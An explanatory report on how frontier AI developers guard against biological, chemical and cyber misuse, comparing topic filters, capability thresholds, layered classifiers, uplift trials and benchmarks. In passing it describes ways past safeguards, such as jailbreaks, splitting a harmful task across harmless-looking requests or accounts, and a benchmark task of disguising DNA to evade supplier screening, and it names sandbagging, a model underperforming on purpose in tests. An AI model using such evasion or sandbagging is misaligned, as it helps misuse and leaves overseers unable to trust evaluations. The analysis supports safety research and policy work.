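# Topic filters and capability thresholds as safeguards against dual-use capabilities in frontier AI models

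## Dual-use capabilities and the ways of guarding against them

A dual-use capability of an AI model is an ability that serves legitimate work but can also help someone cause serious harm. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, have many such abilities because they learn from a large part of the world's scientific and technical writing. Their developers use safeguards (training, filters, monitoring or limits on access) to make the models less likely to give harmful help while keeping them useful for legitimate work. The main concerns are biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

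A student whose cell cultures keep dying might describe the growth medium and cloudy flasks to a chatbot, which suggests bacterial contamination and a way to check for it. Laboratories need such help every day. But viruses multiply only inside living cells, so anyone trying to grow a dangerous one must also keep cultures alive, and the same advice would help them. The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, makes the broader point that knowledge of pathogens lets a model assist vaccine research but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

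Biology dominates this debate, but it is not the only concern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by a model-testing organisation, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the threats the policies most often cover. One reason biology gets so much attention is the scale of the possible harm, and the AI developer Anthropic compares the worst case with COVID-19. Another is that knowledge may be the main thing an attacker lacks. In its framework of August 2025, xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, judged nuclear weapons a lesser concern because strict controls on nuclear material would keep a would-be builder from using a model's instructions. Controls on biological materials are weaker. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the Frontier Model Forum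 noted in 2025 that the law did not require screening and that some sellers did not do it. How much a lack of knowledge holds attackers back is an empirical question, and AI companies have mostly assumed an answer in their policies without establishing it.

Frontier models have become more capable at hacking. In August 2025, xAI rated its models below a human professional at offensive hacking. In June 2026, xAI (2026) wrote that frontier models equipped with software tools could already give attackers meaningful help. That August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its scale.

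### Novices and expert teams

Developers worry about two kinds of actor: novices who want to make an existing weapon but do not know how, and expert teams who have most of the training they need and want to make something new. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the novice as someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its expert team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the danger is that a model could fill the role of a world-class specialist, of whom perhaps a few hundred exist. Anthropic's thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 follow this division. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, likewise distinguishes an individual whom a chatbot guides through the steps from a sophisticated scientist who creates a more potent weapon.

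Risk in both cases is judged by uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. But the safeguards have to work differently. A novice needs help at every step, so is likely to ask many questions about a recognisable subject. An expert may need to ask only a few narrow questions, which can look like ordinary research. Anthropic therefore plans to extend its protections to a wider set of uses for the expert case. It also recommends that the whole industry make its models hard for even well-funded attackers to jailbreak, that is, to trick into answering questions they should refuse. A universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most questions in a forbidden area, is especially useful to a novice, who would otherwise need a new trick at every step.

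### What a model can do, when to act and what to block

Discussions of safeguards often treat three separate questions as one, though each requires different evidence. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, a capability threshold specifies when stronger protection becomes necessary, and a filter determines what the system blocks.

Evaluators normally turn safeguards off when measuring a model's capabilities, because refusals would hide what it can do. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 79.7% without safeguards on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities. In a separate internal test with safeguards on, the same model complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use cyber requests. These results are compatible because the CyberGym score reflects the capability available to someone if the safeguards failed, while the compliance rate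 describes the model with them in place.

A capability threshold is a rule that requires a developer to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a stated level of ability. Anthropic calls this principle an if-then commitment. Developers publish such rules in a risk framework, a policy that sets out which risks they test for and what they will do about them. A filter usually consists of a classifier, a separate model or small added component that labels text as allowed or not allowed. A topic filter is a classifier that blocks text about any subject on a defined list.

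A capability threshold is a rule and a topic filter is a device, so a developer can have either without the other. METR found measures against misuse of the released model in all twelve policies but capability thresholds in only nine. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no thresholds. Even nine is a generous count, because it includes xAI, whose only numerical criterion for biology and chemistry in 2025 was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That criterion tests the safeguard rather than how much the model knows about subjects such as virology.

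The biological and chemical filters in that framework had no threshold and applied to models at any level of ability. A developer whose model tests well below its threshold may have a threshold but no filter yet. Anthropic has both, because a model that crosses its threshold for known weapons must have classifiers. A company that publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may have neither, and any filters it runs on its own servers don't cover copies that run elsewhere.

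A capability threshold depends on accurate evaluation, because the stronger safeguards go unused if a test underestimates the model's capabilities. A topic filter does not need such a test, but its designers must list the right topics, and it burdens legitimate users even when the model could not have helped an attacker.

### Four developers

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. It also trades as SpaceXAI, which the model card describes as another business name of the same firm, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it had gone public and bought the coding start-up Cursor by July 2026. Its approach starts from bottlenecks, the steps an attacker cannot skip, and in 2025 it put topic filters on five of them for biological and chemical weapons. The framework of June 2026 keeps the bottleneck idea and the filters, and provides for full functionality to go only to trusted parties, but it no longer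 lists the five steps or the 1-in-20 criterion. In xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) the company rates the danger of refusing legitimate biology as "equally serious" as that of aiding misuse.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The version in force since July 8, 2026 pairs thresholds with safeguards, including exemptions for trusted users and classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry, which the company says it cannot commit to on its own.

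OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The second version (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In biology, High corresponds roughly to helping a novice make a known weapon, and Critical to helping an expert make a new one. OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention.

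Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, uses Critical Capability Levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. It defines these as the minimal abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Version 3.0, as METR quotes it, bases the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on the uplift a model gives to actors with low to medium resources, compared with the harm expected without generative AI.

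### The path of a request

Suppose the student with the dying cells asks a commercial model her question. The provider first checks her account. Most users get the standard safeguards, while users with vetted access, whose identity and purpose the provider has examined, get looser ones. Anthropic's policy page still includes its October 2024 plan to judge such partners by their trustworthiness and by how beneficial their work is (Anthropic, 2026).

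Next, an input filter checks the question. If it finds forbidden content, the provider returns a refusal before the model processes the request. This is called an API-level block. (An API is the interface through which other software calls the model.) The student's question passes, and the model itself now answers or declines. It has learned to decline through refusal training, in which the developer showed it many harmful requests and rewarded it for turning them down.

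An output filter scores the answer as the model writes it. In Anthropic's plan, the classifier updates its score with each word, so the system does not have to wait for the complete text. This layer is needed because a disguised question can get past the input filter and still produce a recognisably dangerous answer.

Monitoring happens after the model has responded, when no user is waiting, so the provider can take longer to analyze a conversation. Anthropic planned to have a model that needs little compute scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model, with human reviewers for the hard cases. A provider can also look for patterns across a user's sessions to catch someone who has split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. The provider then trains its filters on any new jailbreaks that monitoring finds.

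Real products do not always have every layer. xAI's model card mentions input and topic filters for Grok 4.6 only "on some deployment surfaces". LatchBio, a company that tests models on biological tasks, found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, whereas other developers' models relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. The filters may not have been active on the versions LatchBio tested. Either way, a refusal rate alone does not show which layer refused, and the layers have different weaknesses. A model can take a task's purpose into account but may be vulnerable to a jailbreak, while a filter has to be bypassed separately but does not assess context as the model does.

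### Two kinds of error

Every safeguard that sorts requests makes mistakes in both directions.

| | System blocks it | System lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct block | False negative |
| **Harmless request** | False positive | Correct answer |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that the system lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. A developer can reduce the first to zero by blocking everything, or the second to zero by blocking nothing, so neither rate means much without the other.

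Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, a false positive rate affects far more requests than an equal false negative rate. In a hypothetical set of one million biology questions, 100 are harmful. A filter with a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1% would stop 95 of the harmful questions and miss 5, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the blocked questions would be harmful.

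False negative and false positive rates can also be measured for a model's own refusals, and results for Grok 4.6 show how much they depend on the test. LatchBio gave it 46 tasks that looked like routine research but hid a hazard in attached data or mislabelled files. By xAI's account, it refused 59.2% of these and completed 64.8% of the test's routine tasks, and was the only model tested to pass 50% on both. Its false negative rate was therefore about 41%. Its false positive rate was at most about 35%, since it may have failed some routine tasks without refusing them. By contrast, xAI reports that the model refused 100% of the dangerous biology queries in an internal set. The hidden hazards in LatchBio's tasks probably explain much of the gap. The internal set also contained harmless queries, but xAI gives no false positive rate for it.

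### A taxonomy of safeguards

The path of a request covers only what happens after a model is deployed. The Frontier Model Forum groups the wider range of measures against biological misuse by function and describes the limitations of each.

| Function | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Removing pathogen-engineering protocols from the training data | Useful biology may go too, and the model may infer what is missing |
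| Behavioural alignment | Refusal training | Jailbreaks can bypass it, and further training can undo it |
| Detection and intervention | Classifiers on requests and answers | Users can split a task into harmless-looking steps or across accounts |
| Access control | Identity checks, staged release | Stolen identities can pass, and some legitimate users lose access |
| Support for the wider ecosystem | Helping DNA suppliers screen orders | Databases are incomplete, and not every supplier screens |

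The brief also sorts the measures by where they act. Model-level measures change the model's parameters, system-level measures add filters and monitoring around the model, and societal measures lie outside the developer's product. Some entries were still proposals when the brief appeared in July 2025. For instance, it marks user verification as experimental, while every member's framework already included automated monitoring of inputs and outputs.

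The argument for using several layers of safeguards is that each is imperfect but they fail independently. If three filters each missed one harmful request in ten, and did so independently, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. But independence is a strong assumption, because a request that looks like ordinary research may get past the input filter, the model and the output filter for the same reason. The combined miss rate would then be much closer to one in ten. The Frontier Model Forum makes no claim about which combination works best, since measuring how well safeguards resist new attacks remains an open research problem. Developers therefore have to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, by testing their own systems. Even a good estimate covers only the system tested, and the Forum warns that one company's safeguards may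 become obsolete if others train equally capable models without any.

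## Testing what a model can do

Developers can test a model for dangerous biological abilities in several ways, but the quickest tests least resemble a real attack. A quiz takes minutes and shows whether the model knows the answer, while a laboratory trial takes months and shows whether people with access to the model can do things they otherwise could not. Most published scores come from the quicker tests, so anyone who relies on them has to judge how well correct answers predict success in a laboratory.

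### Written questions

The cheapest tests are multiple-choice. WMDP, which appeared in 2024, is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models) on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the questions cover subjects next to the most dangerous ones. Software marks the answers, so a developer can rerun the test on every version of a model. But picking the right option from a list is easier than producing it, and much of the knowledge is in textbooks anyway. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the research organisation RAND, argue that such tests are generally a poor guide to risk because they measure what a model knows and not how it applies that knowledge. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind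 chatbots.)

Experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks don't mention, and several benchmarks test whether a model can work out why. In BioLP-bench, the model must find an error that researchers planted in a protocol, the written procedure for an experiment. LAB-Bench combines protocol troubleshooting with tasks such as interpreting figures. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) poses practical virology problems that include images.

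Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) lists several statements, and the test-taker must mark every true one and no false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks of this type as having 4 to 10 statements per question. A random guess would succeed about once in 16 tries on the shortest lists and once in 1,000 on the longest. The format helps explain why expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except an AI model or a colleague.

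Models passed that average some time ago. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, reports scores of 59% for that model and 56% for its sibling Mythos 5. But a VCT score measures only written answers, since the test doesn't require anyone to carry out the advice.

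### Tasks for agents

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents, meaning that they used software tools to work through a task in steps. The agents had to complete three parts of assembling a piece of DNA. They had to design short fragments that a supplier could make, disguise fragments so that a supplier's screening would not recognise them, and program a laboratory robot to join fragments together. For comparison, biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience spent a total of 175 hours on the same tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

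| Task | Mean expert score | Range of model scores | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Getting past screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. On the screening task, this can be true only of the four models that answered often enough to get a score. Three others refused every attempt, and one refused more than 90% of them. The comparison also favours the models because all three tasks required code. Biologists normally design fragments with a dedicated program, and several of the experts lost marks because of programming errors. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a companion article from SecureBio, which built the benchmark, suggests that the screening task may be the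 more relevant measure. That task required more biological creativity, and the experts were most competitive on it.

The team also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. A human assistant gave the OpenAI model o4-mini-high the instructions for a standard commercial kit, photographs of the robot and the starting concentrations of DNA. When the model's code failed to run, the assistant passed back the error message and the model corrected the code. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly. This shows that correct code can produce the intended result in the laboratory, but the test covered only one routine step. SecureBio does not claim that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

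A separate worry is that AI agents might supply the expertise needed to use biological design tools, which often lack a simple interface. These tools are programs, many of them AI models trained on biological data, that predict or generate things such as proteins. Lee and colleagues tested whether seven models from 2026 could choose a suitable tool and run it, which an agent would have to do first.

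To test how well models choose tools, the researchers wrote 61 questions and put each to the models twice, once with a list of 53 tools to choose from and once without. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the multiple-choice questions that described a function, such as generating protein structures. All seven did worse when the question described a biological goal with some element of risk. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The researchers wrote the two sets of questions separately, so the questions about biological goals may have been harder.

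In the second part, agents had to operate EVEscape, which predicts mutations that could help a virus evade antibodies, and ESM3, which designs proteins. Agents that attempted the EVEscape task could usually complete it, though few did so every time. Many failures came from a single slip, which the researchers think a person asking follow-up questions might have caught. These were demonstration tasks, and Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and did not check whether any of the proteins would function. The study therefore shows that agents can get started with such tools, but not whether they can design anything dangerous.

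Cyber tests can be more realistic because real cyberattacks also take place on computers. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five of its own tests and further trials by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. In these tests, Opus 5 got better at finding software vulnerabilities but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, a difference that a single score would obscure. There is much less evidence on chemistry, and Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons on this model.

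### Red-teaming and uplift trials

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and assess the help it could give at each stage of making a weapon. They may notice problems that no fixed test covers, such as a plan that looks complete but no competent biologist would follow. Without a comparison group, though, they can judge the quality of the help but not how much more someone could do with it than without it.

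In an uplift trial, some participants have the model, others have only the internet or another resource, and graders compare their work. Zhang and colleagues ran such a trial entirely on computers. Ten people without science backgrounds worked through written benchmarks over two months, with models on some tasks and without them on others. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds typically did one longer task each. With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline claim that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio.

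Novices scored 5.1% on the VCT without models and 27.7% with them, which was higher than the experts' score. Models gave no uplift on one long virology task, where participants scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues think this left little for a model to add. The result matters for judging real attackers, because some of them will already have the right papers.

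Developers have run their own trials, mostly small ones in which participants write a plan. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The comparison may understate what other developers had done, since OpenAI published a study of written threat planning in early 2024.

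Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, with expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the results, reports that participants' virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with the new model, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, which suggests that some of these differences are noise. In the other trial, participants wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page from the same site, expert graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out.

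The AI developer Reflection instead compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a model already in circulation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable protocol would need. The trial measures what Beam adds to the help people can already get from Kimi K3. That is a reasonable comparison for a company deciding whether to release a model, but a model could add nothing by this measure and still help its users far more than the internet does.

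None of these trials tested a plan in a laboratory, so they leave out manual skill, equipment, materials, and the many small failures that a written plan does not show.

### A randomized trial in the laboratory

In a wet-lab trial, participants handle real cells and chemicals. In an early pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work were asked to make bacteria produce a test protein. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

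Between June and August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models. Participants received goals but no protocols or teachers, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

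Five tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind that gene therapies use as a carrier. The other two tasks were pipetting accurately and measuring RNA.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. No single task showed a significant difference in the full group either. Cell culture came closest to one, with success rates of 68.8% with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture difference was significant (79.7% with models, 62.5% without). People with models also tended to get further before they stopped, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

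Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that access to a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval ranges from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than 2.5, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

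The trial leaves open whether the models gave uplift. The planned comparison found none, and the interval around the later estimate includes 1, the value for no effect. But at the success rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

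The trial does make it unlikely that mid-2025 models had a very large effect on novices who used them. The upper end of the interval, 2.62, is about half the fivefold uplift that Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considers. Forecasters in that study thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift.

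Models that beat virologists on the VCT helped novices surprisingly little. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. For the DNA assembly task, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Forty percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Training people to use the models better might close some of the gap, but participants who used them more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not be enough.

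The result needs adjusting in both directions before it can be applied to a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to buy materials or link the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But models have improved since the trial, and some attackers know more biology than the participants did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. No wet-lab trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, though Reflection is in the early stages of running some.

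### Choices that change a result

Two careful teams can report very different abilities for the same model, partly because they handle safeguards differently. Lee and colleagues used the versions that developers offer to customers, so they could not properly test Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which they expected to be among the most capable models. The models' own refusals or the providers' filters stopped most of their attempts at the EVEscape task. RAND counts a blocked attempt as unsuccessful, while Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of the average. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore has a perfect 1.00 for designing fragments in ABC-Bench, even though it refused more than half of the attempts and would have scored below 0.50 if each refusal had counted as zero.

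A developer can test a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals don't lower its score. Anthropic includes a "helpful-only" version of each model in its biological tests, takes several snapshots during training, and reports the highest score from any of them. This score estimates the most the model can do, which may be somewhat more than the released version would do.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's ability. The o4-mini-high model did better with the real robot than in simulation, probably because the assistant kept returning error messages until the code ran. People can be poor at it. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while novices using models scored 42.2%. It's also hard to predict what will help. In the RAND study, adding biological detail to the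 instructions did not reliably improve the agents' results. A test of the model alone therefore measures roughly what a very skilled user could get from it, while a trial with novices measures what beginners get. A determined attacker with time to practise could get results anywhere between the two.

The human baseline also matters. In one test, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, who had spent no more than two to three hours designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties. On average, the model beat at least three quarters of them. That is a demanding comparison, but those people might have done better with a week, and the experts in ABC-Bench might have done better with their usual software. Both results can be described as "better than experts", but neither shows that the model could replace an expert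 on a real project.

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them or provide a warning. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, and the four recent models in its comparison all score more than twice that. Two models have perfect scores on the robot task in ABC-Bench. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and run larger trials with people. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for expert-level biological threats was from May.

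### Why a low score says more than a high one

If every route to a certain weapon requires a particular skill, and a good test shows that a model lacks it, anyone who wants to make the weapon must get that skill elsewhere. A high score doesn't show that the model gives an attacker enough help to make the weapon, because the attacker needs many skills and the test covers only one.

A model's score on one step of an attack doesn't show how much it helps with the whole attack. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, a novice has a 30% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, so the chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. A model that makes one step certain would get a perfect score on a test of that step and raise the chance of completing the attack to 0.81%. This is more than a threefold increase, which could matter a great deal if many people try, but the attack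 would still fail more than 99% of the time.

A low score rules out danger only if attackers need the skill being tested, and some tests don't meet this condition. Claude Opus 5 designed workable DNA that got past at least one screening method for 7 of 10 pathogens, short of the 10 out of 10 that Anthropic sets as its lowest level of concern. But some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders, and an attacker who found one would not need this skill. The testers must also have switched off the model's safeguards and drawn out its full ability, and the model must not have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

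Anthropic's results show how a model can do very well on short, well-defined tasks and then fail to finish a longer project. The company describes its RNA design test as a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, after getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to rank the models firmly.

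Quick tests are mainly useful for showing, through a low score, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. As scores rise, developers must either find that evidence in slower, more realistic trials or treat the model as dangerous without proof. Judging whether a model crosses a threshold also gets harder. In June 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

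## Setting capability thresholds and deciding when they are crossed

Developers have seldom been confident that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Most of the best-known decisions concern models that might have crossed one, so the rules for handling uncertainty have mattered about as much as the thresholds.

### The parts of a threshold

Each if-then rule specifies a harm, an actor, an amount of help and a required safeguard, and someone has to judge whether its condition has been met. Changing any of these parts can make the rule stricter or looser.

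A developer starts by defining the harm it wants to prevent, because that determines which capabilities it tests. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks a capability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be something people could not already cause with the tools of 2021. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it said did not meet these conditions. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

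How much a model helps an attacker depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI's threshold for novices is measured against the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind's against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons against a world whose best AI models date from 2023. A fixed baseline matters because a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor might never see an alarming difference, even if the total increase in risk were large. For example, if five successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the model before, the fifth would leave that chance about 2.5 times as high as at the start.

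A policy can define the required safeguard as a list of measures or as an outcome. Anthropic's early policies listed specific controls for each AI Safety Level (ASL), its name for a package of safeguards, but it now finds such lists "overly rigid" for future models. Its recommendations to the industry instead ask for a strong argument that people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. Developers can adapt such an argument to new methods of attack, but it is harder to verify than a list, which outsiders can check item by item. People can dispute whether the argument succeeds, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good mitigation.

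OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can order slower studies, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory work. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, overseen by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision. They then report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At both companies, the people who run the company make the decision by judging all the evidence.

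### The current thresholds side by side

The table covers Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025. Anthropic calls CB-1 "non-novel" weapons production and CB-2 "novel" weapons production. The table gives only Google DeepMind's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

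| Threshold | Actor | Level of ability | Harm | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly helps them make or obtain a known weapon and use it | Catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls, jailbreak testing and security at least as strong as the present ones |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Stands in for a world-leading specialist, from design to use | As bad as COVID-19 or worse | The same protections over a wider set of uses |
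| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices with basic relevant training | Gives meaningful help to create a known threat | More frequent attacks by non-state groups | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or the model working alone with equipment | Helps develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of one unaided | Possibly millions of deaths | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
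| OpenAI High, cyber | Attackers | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Many more cyberattacks | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Attackers, or the model alone | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
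| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Gives uplift in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Security and deployment measures |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold in biology describe roughly the same kind of novice, and CB-2 and Critical describe roughly the same kind of expert. Google DeepMind's level differs because it refers to expected harm, the probability of an attack multiplied by its severity. Expected harm is closer to what people worry about, but estimating it requires figures for how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, which capability tests don't provide. OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by ability, which is easier to test but a less informative measure of risk.

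Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in how they respond to a crossed threshold than in how they define it. If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would apply its existing protections more widely, whereas OpenAI's text calls for a halt at Critical. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so an Anthropic model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would not cross any threshold because of that skill.

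### Claude Opus 4 and the doubtful case

Before May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2, a baseline that included training models to refuse weapons requests and protecting their weights (numerical parameters) from opportunistic thieves. The next level, ASL-3, adds protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy at the time required Anthropic to move up a level if a model reached a capability threshold. Anthropic also had to move up if it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so the burden of proof was on keeping the weaker safeguards.

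Anthropic had met that burden for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that its next models might need stronger protections. It had not determined whether Claude Opus 4's abilities required ASL-3 protections, but it applied them anyway. It said it did so because acting early would let it test and refine the protections before they were needed, and because its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure the model required. It also ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3 and reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

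The protections were narrow, meant mainly to stop a model from helping someone through the long series of steps that leads to a weapon. They did not try to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic also reported more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit and would be more likely to get caught.

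A simple calculation shows why caution made sense here. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *H* the expected harm if it has and the safeguards are missing, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, which the developer bears whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. If the safeguards would prevent most of the harm, they are worth having whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. When *H* is the harm from a biological attack, even a small *p* is enough, provided that *C* is modest. Anthropic published no such calculation for Opus 4, but it said in February 2026 that it had been able to apply ASL-3 alone and at a reasonable cost. When the required response is to stop developing the model, *C* is much larger, and a small *p* may not justify it.

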